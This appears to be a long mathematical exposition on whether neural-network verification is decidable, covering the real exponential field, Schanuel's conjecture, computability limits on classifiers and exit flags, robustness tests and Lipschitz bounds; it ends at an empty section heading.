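Tarski's method replaces each quantifier with an equivalent condition that has none. It fails here because some formulas with exponentials have no quantifier-free equivalent, as Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recall in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. In 1996, Alex Wilkie proved the weaker result that every such formula is equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are "there is a real number". In the same year, Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

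Schanuel's conjecture limits the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if the only way to get zero by adding rational multiples of them is to multiply each by zero. They are algebraically independent if no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at them. The conjecture states that if β₁, …, β_k are complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, then the list β₁, …, β_k, e^β₁, …, e^β_k contains k algebraically independent numbers. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues apply it to ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5 in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*. The exponentials of these logarithms are 2, 3 and 5, which are rational, so the conjecture implies that the three logarithms are algebraically independent. It also implies that e and π are algebraically independent, which nobody has proved.

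This matters because an algorithm cannot confirm that a number is zero by approximating it. Computing ln 2 + ln 3 − ln 6 to a million digits does not rule out a nonzero digit later, but the rule for adding logarithms proves that the value is exactly 0. Schanuel's conjecture implies, roughly, that whenever an expression of this kind equals 0, there is an algebraic explanation that a search will eventually find.

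Berarducci and Gallinaro's version of the decidability theorem gives a simple algorithm. Their axioms describe an ordered field with a function that equals 1 at 0 and is its own derivative, and require every non-empty set definable by a formula to have a least upper bound if it has an upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, these axioms prove or refute every sentence about the real exponential function. An algorithm can therefore list all proofs from the axioms until it reaches either a proof that a violation exists or a proof that none does. This would be hopelessly slow, but the axioms are true, so any proof it finds is valid even if Schanuel's conjecture is false. The conjecture guarantees only that the search ends. *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) makes the same point about Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm, so a verifier built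 on either algorithm would be sound today, and complete if the conjecture is true.

Macintyre and Wilkie showed that the theory's decidability is equivalent to a statement weaker than Schanuel's conjecture, so the theory could be decidable even if the conjecture is false. As Karimov and colleagues formulate the weaker statement, an algorithm receives a system of exponential equations and one further exponential expression. It must compute a whole number η such that, at every nonsingular solution of the system, the expression is either exactly zero or larger than 1/η in absolute value. (A solution is nonsingular if the equations pin it down well enough for Newton's method to approximate it.) Given η, a sufficiently precise approximation of the expression determines whether it is zero. Such an η always exists, but it is not known whether an algorithm can compute it.

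Both problems were still open in November 2026. That month, D'Aquino and Eterović took Schanuel's conjecture as an unproved hypothesis in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026). In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) listed the decidability of the real exponential field as a conjecture. Karimov and colleagues report that leading number theorists of the 1970s thought Schanuel's conjecture very likely true and extremely hard to prove, and that little has changed since.

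### Which activations the equivalence needs

Isac and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units exactly when Tarski's problem has a positive answer. NLReLU is a less common activation, defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1). The translation into exponentials shows that a positive answer would make verification decidable for any selection of these activations. Proving the converse requires expressing multiplication and the exponential function using only network units and linear conditions.

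They do this by building a logarithm. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. For x between 0 and 1, they take two further variables a and b and require σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then

a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

because a = ln x − ln(1 − x), 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x), and NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x). Once logarithms are available, the product r = pq of two positive numbers becomes the linear condition ln r = ln p + ln q, and y = e^x becomes x = ln y. A verifier for these networks could then decide any sentence that says some real numbers satisfy given exponential equations and inequalities. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that deciding such existential sentences is enough to decide the whole theory.

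Isac and colleagues write that this direction currently requires NLReLU, and they plan to remove it. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether networks with sigmoid units alone are easier to verify. They are not, by the following argument, which is not in their paper. Let a be a negative input, add inputs c and k, and impose the conditions

σ(k) = 2/3 and σ(c) = 1 − 2σ(a).

The condition on k forces k = ln 2, and then 1 − σ(c + k) = e^a. If x = σ(c), adding ln 2 to c doubles the ratio x/(1 − x), so σ(c + k) = 2x/(1 + x) and 1 − σ(c + k) = (1 − x)/(1 + x). Substituting x = 1 − 2σ(a) gives σ(a)/(1 − σ(a)), which is e^a. For example, if a = −1, then σ(a) ≈ 0.2689, so σ(c) ≈ 0.4621 and c ≈ −0.1518. Then σ(c + k) ≈ 0.6321, and 1 − 0.6321 = 0.3679, which is e^-1 to four places.

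Multiplication follows from e^a·e^b = e^(a+b). If u and v lie between −1 and 1, then (u + 2)/4 and (v + 2)/4 lie between 1/4 and 3/4, so they equal e^a and e^b for some negative a and b, and

uv = 16·e^(a+b) − 2u − 2v − 4.

A solution of an existential sentence contains finitely many numbers, so one extra variable can scale them all into this range. The values of the exponential function can also be kept bounded, because Macintyre and Wilkie showed that it is enough to decide existential sentences in which the exponential appears only as exp(1/(1 + x²)), where the exponent stays between 0 and 1. So verifying networks that use only sigmoid activations is equivalent to Tarski's problem. The same is true of networks that use only tanh, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1.

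All of this needs only one hidden layer if the property can link inputs to outputs, as Isac and colleagues' definition allows. If the input and output conditions are separate, one hidden layer is not enough to encode Tarski's problem. Isac and colleagues credit Ivanov and colleagues with a proof that verifying networks with one hidden layer is decidable, and for separate linear conditions a change of variables shows why. Let zᵢ = e^(xᵢ/N) for each input xᵢ, where N is a common denominator of the weights and of the coefficients in the input conditions. Every exponential in the query then becomes a product of powers of the zᵢ and of a constant t = e^(1/M), for some whole number M. Tarski's method eliminates the zᵢ and leaves polynomials in t with integer coefficients. Because e is transcendental, a nonzero polynomial of this kind cannot be zero at t, so approximating t is enough to find its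 sign. With a second hidden layer, the query contains exponentials of quotients of exponentials, which this substitution does not remove.

### Properties with a margin

We can verify the toy network without this theory. Its sigmoid unit receives at most 1, so the largest output is 4·σ(1) = 4/(1 + e^-1). Since e^-1 lies between 0.36 and 0.37, that output lies between 2.91 and 2.95, and the property y ≤ 3 holds.

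The same approach works for any property f(x) ≤ b on a bounded box X, if the maximum of f on X is not exactly b. A verifier divides X into smaller boxes and computes rational upper and lower bounds on f in each. As the boxes shrink and the approximations of e^x improve, the bounds converge to the true values. If f stays below b by some margin, all the upper bounds eventually fall below b. If f exceeds b somewhere, it also exceeds b at a nearby rational point, where a good enough approximation confirms the violation. Failure is therefore semi-decidable without assuming any conjecture, and "holds" answers based on correct bounds don't depend on one either.

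The procedure can run forever when the largest value is exactly b. For example, f(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) satisfies f(x) ≤ 1 for x between −1 and 1, because the two terms always add up to exactly 1. But a verifier that bounds the terms separately on an interval from p to q gets the upper bound σ(q) + σ(−p) = 1 + σ(q) − σ(p), which exceeds 1 however short the interval is. A little algebra settles this example, but it is an open problem whether some algorithm can recognise every case where the largest value is exactly b.

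Wurm points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that with sigmoid-like activations, a Turing machine may be unable to determine which output is largest, even for a single run of the network. The difficult case is an exact tie between two outputs. Karimov and colleagues describe algorithms that can test whether the two are equal. These algorithms never give a wrong answer, but the proof that they always stop relies on Schanuel's conjecture.

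### Reachability with a tolerance

A verifier can be made to stop on every instance if its user accepts a small error. Isac and colleagues consider the reachability problem, deciding whether a single-output network can produce a value of at least 0 on some allowed input. With tolerance ε, the threshold drops to −ε. They report the known result that this relaxed problem is NP-complete for activations such as ReLU and sigmoid, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input.

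Lowering the threshold by itself only moves the tie, where the largest output equals the threshold, from 0 to −ε. The tolerance helps if the algorithm may give either answer when the largest output lies between −ε and 0. A "yes" answer then has a short proof, consisting of an input with few digits and an approximate computation of the network's output on it.

Isac and colleagues also show how to turn any combination of linear conditions on the outputs into one reachability question. They add units to the network until a single output is non-negative exactly when the conditions hold. For example, if p is non-negative exactly when one condition holds, and q exactly when another does, then −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q) is non-negative exactly when both hold. To negate the condition p ≥ 0, they add an input e with 0 < e ≤ 1 and use −e − p, which can be non-negative only if p is negative. These additions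 enlarge the network by an amount proportional to the length of the conditions. But if the new output only has to be at least −ε, strict inequalities are no longer enforced. When p = 0 the new output is −e, which is above −ε for small enough e, so the relaxed question accepts a case that the original condition excluded.

*Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines a delta-complete procedure, which takes a formula and a positive rational number δ. The procedure answers "unsat" only if the formula has no solution, and "δ-sat" only if the formula has a solution after every condition is relaxed by δ, so that t > 0 becomes t > −δ and t = 0 becomes |t| ≤ δ. If the relaxed formula has a solution but the original does not, the definition allows either answer. For verification, the formula describes a violation, such as f(x) − b > 0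 with x in X.

| Largest value of f on X | Permitted answer | Does f(x) ≤ b hold on X? |
|---|---|---|
| Above b | δ-sat | No |
| Above b − δ, up to and including b | Either | Yes |
| At most b − δ | unsat | Yes |

"Unsat" is therefore an exact proof that the property holds. "δ-sat" means only that some input violates the property or comes within δ of violating it. The tie σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1 falls in the middle row, and a procedure that relies on numerical bounds will answer "δ-sat" however small δ is. A user who can accept a bound of 1.001 can check that instead and is certain to get "unsat" with any δ up to 0.001.

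In a companion paper, the same three authors prove that these relaxed questions are decidable when every variable has a bounded range and every function can be computed from approximations. Deciding them is NP-complete for existential formulas with functions such as exp and sin, which a machine can approximate in polynomial time.

The meaning of δ also depends on how one writes the formula. If f appears as one long expression, δ relaxes only the final comparison. If every unit has its own variable and equation, each equation may be off by δ. A later weight of 1,000 then turns an error of 0.001 into an error of 1, so a reported near-violation may be far from anything the network computes. Isac and colleagues distinguish tolerance on the final output from tolerance on every neuron, and leave comparing the two to later work.

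### Sine activations

Adding sine can make exact verification undecidable. Formulas with exponentials can define only those sets of real numbers that are finite collections of intervals and points. But sine is zero at infinitely many separate points, so a formula with sine can define the integers. The conditions 3 < p < 4 and sin(p) = 0 force p = π, and n is then an integer exactly when sin(pn) = 0.

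Any polynomial equation in whole numbers can therefore be written as a sentence about real numbers. No algorithm can decide whether any given equation of this kind has a solution, so none can decide all such sentences. Isac and colleagues' four activations can express multiplication, so a network that combines them with sine units can encode these equations too, and verifying such networks is undecidable if the inputs may be any real numbers. Daniel Richardson had already shown in 1968 that even problems with one variable can be undecidable for expressions that combine sin, exp and absolute values with arithmetic and the constants π and ln 2.

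The proof needs an unbounded input domain. On a bounded box, every unit of a feedforward network with continuous activations receives values from a bounded range, so a sine unit goes through only finitely many oscillations. According to *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020), the theory of the reals with exp, and with sin and cos restricted to a bounded interval, is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Local robustness is therefore decidable for sine networks if the conjecture is true, as it is for sigmoid networks.

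### Exact real weights and finite formats

A BSS machine cannot compute σ(x) exactly for every real x, for the same reason that it cannot compute e^x. It also cannot verify all sigmoid networks with real weights. One example is the network f(x) = σ(0·x + w) − v with the property f(x) ≤ 0, which holds exactly when v ≥ σ(w). To decide this for every w and v, the machine would have to separate the plane along the curve v = σ(w). But it can compare only polynomials in w and v, and no piece of the sigmoid curve is a piece of a polynomial curve. The counting argument that ruled out e^x therefore applies again, and the problem is undecidable for BSS machines, whatever real constants they contain.

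This argument doesn't apply to rational weights, but exact storage gives no usable advantage there. A BSS machine with rational constants can do no more on rational instances than a Turing machine can, so Tarski's problem is open for both.

If a Turing machine can only approximate the weights, the continuity theorem rules out exact verification, as it does for ReLU networks. The relaxed version of the problem is still decidable on bounded inputs, because small errors in the weights cause small errors in the output.

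Every property of a network is decidable in finite-width arithmetic, but the result applies to the routine the chip uses in place of σ. For example, σ(40) is slightly less than 1 in real arithmetic, but a standard 64-bit floating-point program that evaluates 1/(1 + e^-40) returns exactly 1 because 1 + e^-40 rounds to 1. The property σ(x) < 1 therefore holds for the mathematical network but fails for the program.

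## Classifiers whose inputs and weights are known only approximately

The network f(x) = w·ReLU(x) has a single weight. Since f(1) = w, the property f(1) ≤ 0 holds exactly when w ≤ 0. Whether a verifier can decide this property depends only on how it receives w, because there is only one input to check and ReLU is piecewise linear.

Let w be the number x_P from the first section, which is 0 if the program P never halts and positive if it does. As with the bias in that section, a Turing machine that receives approximations of w will find a violation if there is one, but no Turing machine can decide for every such w whether the property holds. A BSS machine can compare w with zero in one step.

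But no trained network has a weight like this, because stored weights are exact binary fractions. In the standard 32-bit format, no positive number is smaller than 2^-149. A Turing machine that works on exact rationals and an ordinary chip can therefore both decide the property for any weight in a file.

A safety claim may involve quantities that are known only approximately. An analog chip may represent a weight by an electrical conductance, and a camera measures the brightness of light, which is not a stored number. Better instruments measure such quantities more precisely, but never exactly. Researchers also treat the correct answer to a classification problem as a function on the real numbers, even when the program that approximates it uses stored fractions.

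### Why no algorithm can label every point

The first section used continuity to show that a computable classifier that labels every point of the plane must give every point the same label. Boche and colleagues give a condition that also covers other domains. A classifier that puts every point of a domain into one of finitely many classes is computable exactly when every class is semi-decidable, meaning that each class has a procedure that confirms its members. If the classes are semi-decidable, an algorithm can run all the procedures side by side on an input until one confirms membership, which gives the label. Conversely, if the classifier is computable, running it on a member of a class confirms that the input belongs there.

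Boche and colleagues consider only computable inputs, for which some program supplies the approximations. There are gaps between the computable numbers, so the argument from connectedness doesn't apply to them directly, but bisection leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an algorithm labels every computable number from 0 to 1 and gives 0 and 1 different labels. We can find the label of ½, keep a half-interval whose ends have different labels, and repeat this with the interval we kept. The intervals shrink to a single number c, which is computable because this procedure approximates it. By the continuity theorem, the algorithm gives every computable number close enough to c the same label as c. But the ends of the later intervals are that close to c and have different labels, so no such algorithm exists.

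The problem disappears if there is a gap between the classes. In an example from the paper, one class contains the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the other contains those strictly between 2 and 3, and no other inputs are allowed. Comparing the input with 1.5 always gives the answer. The problem arises only if a computable input in one class has members of another class arbitrarily close to it. Boche and colleagues also make a stronger claim, which is false, that a classifier is never computable if two of its classes are at distance zero from each other. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 are at distance zero from those strictly between 1 and 2, but comparing the input with 1 still separates them because 1 is not an allowed input.

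Many applications also need a label for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. If the classifier in the example must label every number strictly between 0 and 3, and answer "neither" from 1 to 2, there is no longer a gap between the classes and no algorithm can compute the labels. The same problem arises for an image classifier that must reject unfamiliar pictures, at the boundary between the pictures it should reject and those it should accept.

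Boche and colleagues locate the failure in the last step, which turns the network's scores into a label and is discontinuous where two scores tie. The scores themselves are computable functions of the input when the weights are computable and the activation is a common one such as ReLU or the sigmoid. A BSS machine can carry out the last step exactly for a ReLU network with any real weights, and a Turing machine can do so if the weights and inputs are exact rationals.

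An algorithm that works from approximations can still label every input if it is allowed to be wrong on a small set of them. Boche and colleagues mention an existing notion in which the algorithm always stops and its errors lie in a set of length, area or volume below 2^-n, where the user chooses n. For example, to separate negative numbers from the rest, the algorithm can read x to within 2^-(n+2) and use the sign of the approximation. Any errors then lie within 2^-(n+2) of zero. Errors can still be common even when this set is small, because many of the inputs that occur in practice may lie near the boundary.

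### Exit flags

An exit flag indicates whether a computation has succeeded. Boche and colleagues consider a true function f, a computable approximation g and a tolerated error ε. The flag is 1 at x if |f(x) − g(x)| < ε, and 0 otherwise. It is therefore a classifier with two labels, and if it is computable on a connected domain, it must be constant. This is possible only if g is within ε of f everywhere on the domain or nowhere on it.

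The paper illustrates this with a step function f, here taken to be −1 for negative x and 1 otherwise. Its approximation, g(x) = (2/π)·arctan(x), rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is within ε = 0.1 of f when |x| is greater than about 6.31. Whenever |x| exceeds this threshold, an algorithm can confirm it by approximating |x| precisely enough. Replacing x by 1,000x in the formula for g reduces the threshold to about 0.0063. But no computable function can approximate f on the whole line with an error below 1, because computable functions are continuous and f jumps by 2 at zero.

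The example also shows that the obstacle can be small. An algorithm that compares |x| with the threshold can report success above it and failure below it, and runs forever only at the two points where they are equal. An algorithm that must always stop can instead read x to within 0.01 and request help unless |x| is certainly above the threshold. It then catches every error and requests help unnecessarily only in two intervals, each at most 0.02 wide.

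Boche and colleagues apply their result to whether autonomous systems can recognise when they don't know the answer. They conclude that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will request human help whenever computability limits its performance, but add that it is unclear how much non-computability matters in practice. The theorem rules out only a flag that is raised whenever help is needed and never otherwise, and a car that can sometimes ask for help unnecessarily doesn't need such a flag. A bigger practical difficulty is that the cautious program above relies on a formula for f, and nobody has one when f is whether a pedestrian is ahead.

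Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, had already proved a stronger result for optimisation problems. Their flag indicates whether an algorithm has produced K correct digits of a solution. No algorithm can compute this flag, even with an oracle (a hypothetical device) that supplies the true solution. Randomised algorithms can't compute it with probability above one half either. An oracle for the flag, however, would make it possible to compute K correct digits. Checking an answer can therefore be harder than finding it, whereas for problems in NP a proposed solution is easy to check.

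### What rounding removes and what it leaves

None of these obstacles arises if there are only finitely many inputs. Boche and colleagues point out that an algorithm can then store every input's label in a table, so every classifier on a bounded set of whole-number inputs, such as all 8-bit images of a fixed size, is computable. The theorem shows that a correct table exists but gives no way to find the labels. On an unbounded set of whole numbers, classification can still be impossible. For example, no algorithm can label every n according to whether the n-th program halts.

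A network can replace such a table. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that if an ideal classifier gives neighbouring floating-point inputs the same class, some floating-point network makes exactly the same predictions. Interval analysis, which passes ranges of values through the layers, is enough to prove that this network is robust. The result is also an existence theorem, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

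If the original problem involves real numbers, someone still has to choose a quantised problem that represents it faithfully. Boche and colleagues study what happens when f(x) is replaced by the value of f at the whole number nearest x. They state that if f is not computable and ε is small enough, no algorithm can determine for every x whether the replacement changes the result by less than ε.

The flag is 1 at every whole number because rounding changes nothing there, and a computable flag on the whole line must be constant. So if rounding changes the result by ε or more at some computable input, the flag is not computable. This argument applies even to computable functions such as f(x) = x, where the flag indicates whether x lies within ε of a whole number. A step function that jumps only at the midpoints where rounding jumps is an exception to the published statement. It is not computable,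 but rounding its input never changes its value, so the flag is always 1.

For f(x) = x, an algorithm can answer except when x is exactly ε from the nearest whole number. The obstacle is more serious if f is not computable, because then no general check of a digital version against the original problem can exist. An algorithm that could confirm, for every ε, whether a proposed value was within ε of f(x) could also compute f(x), by trying rational values until it confirmed one.

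### A robustness test with three outcomes

Crook and colleagues obtain a positive result by allowing the classifier to leave some points unlabelled. Their robustness test takes such a classifier, a reference point and a radius r. It returns 1 if every point in the closed ball of radius r around the reference point gets the same label, and 0 if two points in the ball get different labels. Otherwise it runs forever. They prove that this test is computable whenever closed balls are compact, as they are in Euclidean space of any finite dimension.

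A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them are enough to cover it. Suppose the classifier gives every point in the ball the same label. Because the classifier is continuous, it also gives that label to a neighbourhood of each point. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the ball, because the ball is compact, so a search will eventually find a finite cover. The test runs this search alongside a second one, which tries the classifier on rational points in the ball until it finds two with different labels.

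For a one-dimensional example, let s(x) = w·ReLU(x) − 1, and label an input "high" if s(x) > 0 and "low" if s(x) < 0. An input with s(x) = 0 gets no label. Suppose that w is ½, but the verifier can only approximate it. The boundary between the classes is then at x = 2. With 5 as the reference input, three radii give the three outcomes:

| Radius | Inputs in the ball | Lowest score | What approximations of w show | Outcome |
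|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 7 | s(3) = 3w − 1 = 0.5 | If w is within 0.1 of ½, s(3) is at least 0.2 | 1: every input is "high" |
| 3 | 2 to 8 | s(2) = 2w − 1 = 0 | If w is within δ of ½, s(2) may lie anywhere from −2δ to 2δ | No answer |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | s(1) = w − 1 = −0.5 | If w is within 0.1 of ½, s(1) is at most −0.4 and s(5) is at least 1 | 0: the ball contains both labels |

More precision never resolves the case of radius 3. But a Turing machine given w as the exact fraction ½, or a BSS machine with w in a register, computes s(2) = 0 and can answer "holds", because the definition used for ReLU networks above counts a tie as robust. A chip with finite-width arithmetic can also give an answer, but only for the value of w it has stored.

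In this example, the test gives an answer at every radius except 3. Crook and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can compute this critical radius to any accuracy if some input gets a different label from the reference point and every shell around the reference point, however thin, contains a labelled point. Here the critical radius is 5 − 1/w, so if w lies between 0.49 and 0.51, the radius lies between 2.95 and 3.04. However precisely the algorithm locates the radius, it can't determine whether the classifier is robust at exactly 3.

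A user who needs an answer in finite time can run the test at radii 2.9 and 3.1 in parallel and stop when it returns 1 at radius 2.9 or 0 at radius 3.1. At least one must happen, because the critical radius is above 2.9 or below 3.1.

The test is also useful for measurements with a fixed error. Crook and colleagues consider a classifier that separates gravitational waves from noise in data from the LIGO detectors. If the sensors are accurate to within ε and the ball of radius ε around a measurement contains inputs with both labels, the reported label may depend on measurement error alone. Similarly, a floating-point program can explicitly report that it has no answer when its accumulated rounding errors are too large for it to classify an input.

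The same approach covers uncertain training data. If the training procedure is computable, a small enough shift in a data point can't change an input's label to a different one, although the label may disappear. Adding a point can have a much larger effect. In one of Crook and colleagues' plots, a single extra point clearly moves the line between the two classes. They prove that if the input space is compact, a three-valued test can also determine whether one extra training point could change a given input's label. They don't intend any of these procedures for practical use and make no claims about running time.

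### Two meanings of verification

Boche and colleagues describe their own result as negative and Crook and colleagues' result as positive, in the same setting. They say the results differ because Crook and colleagues start from a computable classifier and ask which of its properties an algorithm can check, whereas Boche and colleagues ask whether a classification problem has a computable classifier at all. In the example above, no algorithm can compute the labels from approximations if the input 2 must be labelled "high", but an algorithm can compute all the other labels if 2 may remain unlabelled.

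Crook and colleagues use "verification" to mean comparing a given classifier with a stated property, while Boche and colleagues use it to mean guaranteeing that the classifier's labels agree with the truth. Local robustness only compares the classifier's labels with each other, so a classifier that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is robust at every radius, and the test of Crook and colleagues will return 1 for it. It may still be possible to prove that a particular network is locally robust even if the true labelling is not computable.

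The two meanings coincide on any region where the user already knows the correct label. Crook and colleagues give the example of a system that detects attacks on a computer network, and a region where every input indicates an attack. A verifier can confirm that the classifier reports an attack throughout this region, or find an input where it misses one. The result does not cover inputs outside such regions. For an image classifier, the known regions may be only small balls around labelled photographs.

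### Computing bounds with sets

Domain theory, a branch of mathematics that describes computation as a gradual gain of information, leads to more practical algorithms. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) represents partial knowledge of a number by an interval that contains it. A smaller interval carries more information. In this framework, a map between sets is robust if enlarging the input set by a small enough amount enlarges the output set by as little as one likes.

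A classifier in this framework may return a set of possible classes. Zhou and colleagues prove that a robust set-valued version of a non-constant classifier must return more than one class for some input. In the example above, it returns both "low" and "high" at x = 2. With only two classes, returning both is no more informative than giving no answer, as in Crook and colleagues' approach, but with three classes, returning two would still exclude one. A tightest robust version always exists, and it returns several classes only on the boundaries between them. Whether an algorithm can compute it in general is an open problem.

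The scores are easier to handle because they are continuous. The Lipschitz constant of a function on a region is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in input. If the winning score at a reference input exceeds every other score by at least m, and the differences between the scores have Lipschitz constants of at most L within distance m/L of that input, then the class can't change within that distance. In the example, s(5) = 1.5 and L = ½, which gives a radius of 3, exactly the critical value. For most networks, this method gives a radius smaller than the true one. An estimate of L that is too high is safe because it only shrinks the radius, but one that is too low can certify a radius within which the class changes.

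To bound L, Zhou and colleagues compute the slopes of the network with interval arithmetic. ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, and at zero they use the whole interval from 0 to 1. The chain rule then gives an interval that contains every slope on a small box of inputs. Their algorithm does this for a collection of boxes, discards those that cannot contain the steepest point, halves the rest in every direction, and repeats. The bounds on L are correct at every stage.

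These bounds converge to L for networks with differentiable activations, such as the sigmoid, and for ReLU networks in general position, as almost all ReLU networks are. For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, general position means that no two of the lines where a unit switches on or off are parallel, and no three meet at a point. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is not in general position. Its output is always zero, but interval arithmetic subtracts the two slopes at zero as if they were independent and gives a range of −1 to 1. The upper bound on L therefore never falls below 1 on any region that contains zero.

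Zhou and colleagues tested their program on a random network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. They chose a tiny square of inputs around the point where the two switching lines cross. The program found L ≈ 0.3227 after five rounds of halving. Three other tools with sound methods but ordinary floating-point implementations all returned 0.0411, which is 87% too low. CLEVER, a statistical estimator, returned 0.2816. All four errors disappeared on larger squares, but in another experiment, on a larger region and a network with 3,000 hidden units, CLEVER estimated L at about 127 when the correct value was about 2.45.

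The program is practical only for networks with up to about ten inputs, because with n inputs each round of halving can replace a box with 2^n smaller ones. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, one round would create 2^784 boxes, though the program did bound L on one small region of such images without any halving. Its running time grew almost linearly with the depth and width of the networks.

Some inputs, such as a sound signal that varies continuously with time, can't be described by finitely many numbers. Mathematicians often represent such inputs as points in an infinite-dimensional space, where closed balls are not compact. For example, the unit ball in the space of square-summable sequences contains (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …) and so on. Any two of these points are √2 apart, so finitely many small balls can't cover them all. The search of Crook and colleagues may therefore never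 find a finite cover, even if the classifier gives every point the same label.

Bennett and Farjudian (2026), in *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification*, address this by using a construction by Mikhail Gromov to embed the space in a larger compact one. The embedding at most doubles distances, so small input changes stay small, and a robust analysis on the compact space gives a robust approximation on the original. For one family of sequence spaces, which includes the square-summable sequences, they also describe a countable collection of sets from which an algorithm could build its approximations. They leave effective representations for more general spaces to future work.

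## Computing a network with guaranteed accuracy or stability

A verifier checks a trained network. An alternative is a training algorithm that outputs only networks with the desired property. Such algorithms exist for modest guarantees, such as fitting the training data to within a chosen error. For some stronger guarantees, no such algorithm can exist if the computer receives only approximations of the data, but most of these impossibility results no longer hold if it receives the data exactly.

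### Recovering a network from its outputs

Boche and colleagues ask whether a learner can find a hidden target network of known architecture from n inputs and the labels the target produces for them. Different weights can produce the same function, so the learner succeeds if its weights come within ε of any weights that produce the target's function. The learner has to succeed on only one helpful data set for each target.

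They prove that every learner fails on some target with computable weights, whatever ε and n are. The theorem covers networks with at least one hidden layer and at least three units in the first. The activation must be computable, must not be a straight line, and must change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The training inputs come from a bounded region with a non-empty interior.

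Three ReLU units are enough to make a narrow spike:

g_k(x) = k·ReLU(x) − 2k·ReLU(x − 1/k²) + k·ReLU(x − 2/k²).

This function rises from 0 to 1/k and falls back to 0 within an interval of length 2/k². For k = 30,000, the spike is about 0.00003 high, so every label is nearly 0, but its slope is 30,000. In a network with one hidden layer of three units, each slope is a sum of at most three products of two weights, so at least one weight must be 100 or more in absolute value.

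A learner that computes from approximations of arbitrary real data is continuous, so its weights stay below some bound B when the inputs come from the bounded region and the labels lie between −1 and 1. Every g_k produces such labels. For large enough k, any weights that produce g_k exceed B by more than ε, so the learner misses this target on every data set. Boche and colleagues instead compare two sequences of networks whose outputs converge while their weights move apart.

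The theorem depends on the weights having no upper limit. If they have a known limit, finitely many weight vectors are enough to come within ε of every target. The learner can ignore the labels and treat the first coordinate of the first input as a position on a path through these vectors. Whoever chooses the data set then only has to set that coordinate correctly. Boche and colleagues use the same technique in a positive result for networks with integer weights and data, where one data point encodes the entire target.

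A learner that can compare numbers exactly doesn't need a limit on the weights. It can scale the first coordinate to a number x between 0 and 1 and output the k-th rational weight vector, where k is 1/x rounded down. This works on a BSS machine, and on a Turing machine if the data are exact rationals. It fails if the learner gets only approximations of the data, because 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0, and the learner must also give an answer at x = 0. In finite-width arithmetic the weights are bounded, but n data points may contain too few bits to single out every network.

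The published theorem also covers learners that only have to work on computable data, but it is false for them. Its proof assumes that such learners are uniformly continuous, and they need not be. The counterexample uses an algorithm that runs every program that might approximate a number and lists an interval of length 2^-(e+1) around the approximation from the e-th program. These intervals cover every computable number between 0 and 1, but their total length is at most ½, so no finite part of the list covers all of these numbers. An algorithm can use the list to compute a continuous function that is larger at numbers that are covered later in the list. This function has a value at every computable x and no upper bound, so it can replace 1/x in the learner above.

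In ordinary training, the data is chosen without using the target network's weights. The target may spike between two data points without changing any of the labels, so no method can detect the spike from the data.

### Fitting the training data

Fitting the data is easier than recovering the target. Boche and colleagues prove that, for any computable activation, an algorithm can find a network that reproduces all n labels to within ε. The algorithm goes through the networks with rational weights one by one. It can compute each network's errors on the data to within ε/4 and stop at the first network whose computed errors are all below ε/2. The search ends because some rational network is close enough to the target at the n data points. The network it finds may depend on the approximations it receives.

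Boche and colleagues point out that their algorithm is far too slow to use, and that a lookup table would fit the training data just as well. To extend the guarantee to other inputs, they assume a known limit on the target network's weights, which also limits how fast its output can change. For example, suppose the target and the learned network have slopes of at most 10 and agree to within 0.005 at every data point. At distance r from a data point, they differ by at most 0.005 + 20r, so they agree to within 0.01 at distances up to 0.00025. 2,000 evenly spaced data points are enough to guarantee this accuracy for a single input between 0 and 1. But with 100 inputs, even a grid with only two values per input has 2^100 data points.

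The search also assumes that some network of the chosen architecture produced the labels. Without this assumption, a natural goal is to minimize the error. Boche and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can get close to the smallest possible error on every data set, even for simple networks. To see why, suppose the input 0 has label 0 and the input t has label 1. If t > 0, the network ReLU(x)/t fits both exactly. If t = 0, the same input has two labels, and the smallest possible mean squared error is ¼. An algorithm that receives approximations of t = 0 must eventually output some network, and it would output the same network for some tiny positive t. For that t, the network has nearly the same value at both inputs, so its error is about ¼ or more, although the smallest possible error is 0.

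If the data are exact rationals, a Turing machine or a BSS machine can use Tarski's method to decide whether some ReLU network of a given architecture achieves a given error. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved this training problem complete for ∃ℝ, the complexity class defined by the existential theory of the reals. Optimal training is therefore harder than searching a trained ReLU network for a violation, unless ∃ℝ equals NP. In finite-width arithmetic, a program can try every set of weights, but this would take far too long for any useful network.

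### Stable classifiers that the training loss cannot identify

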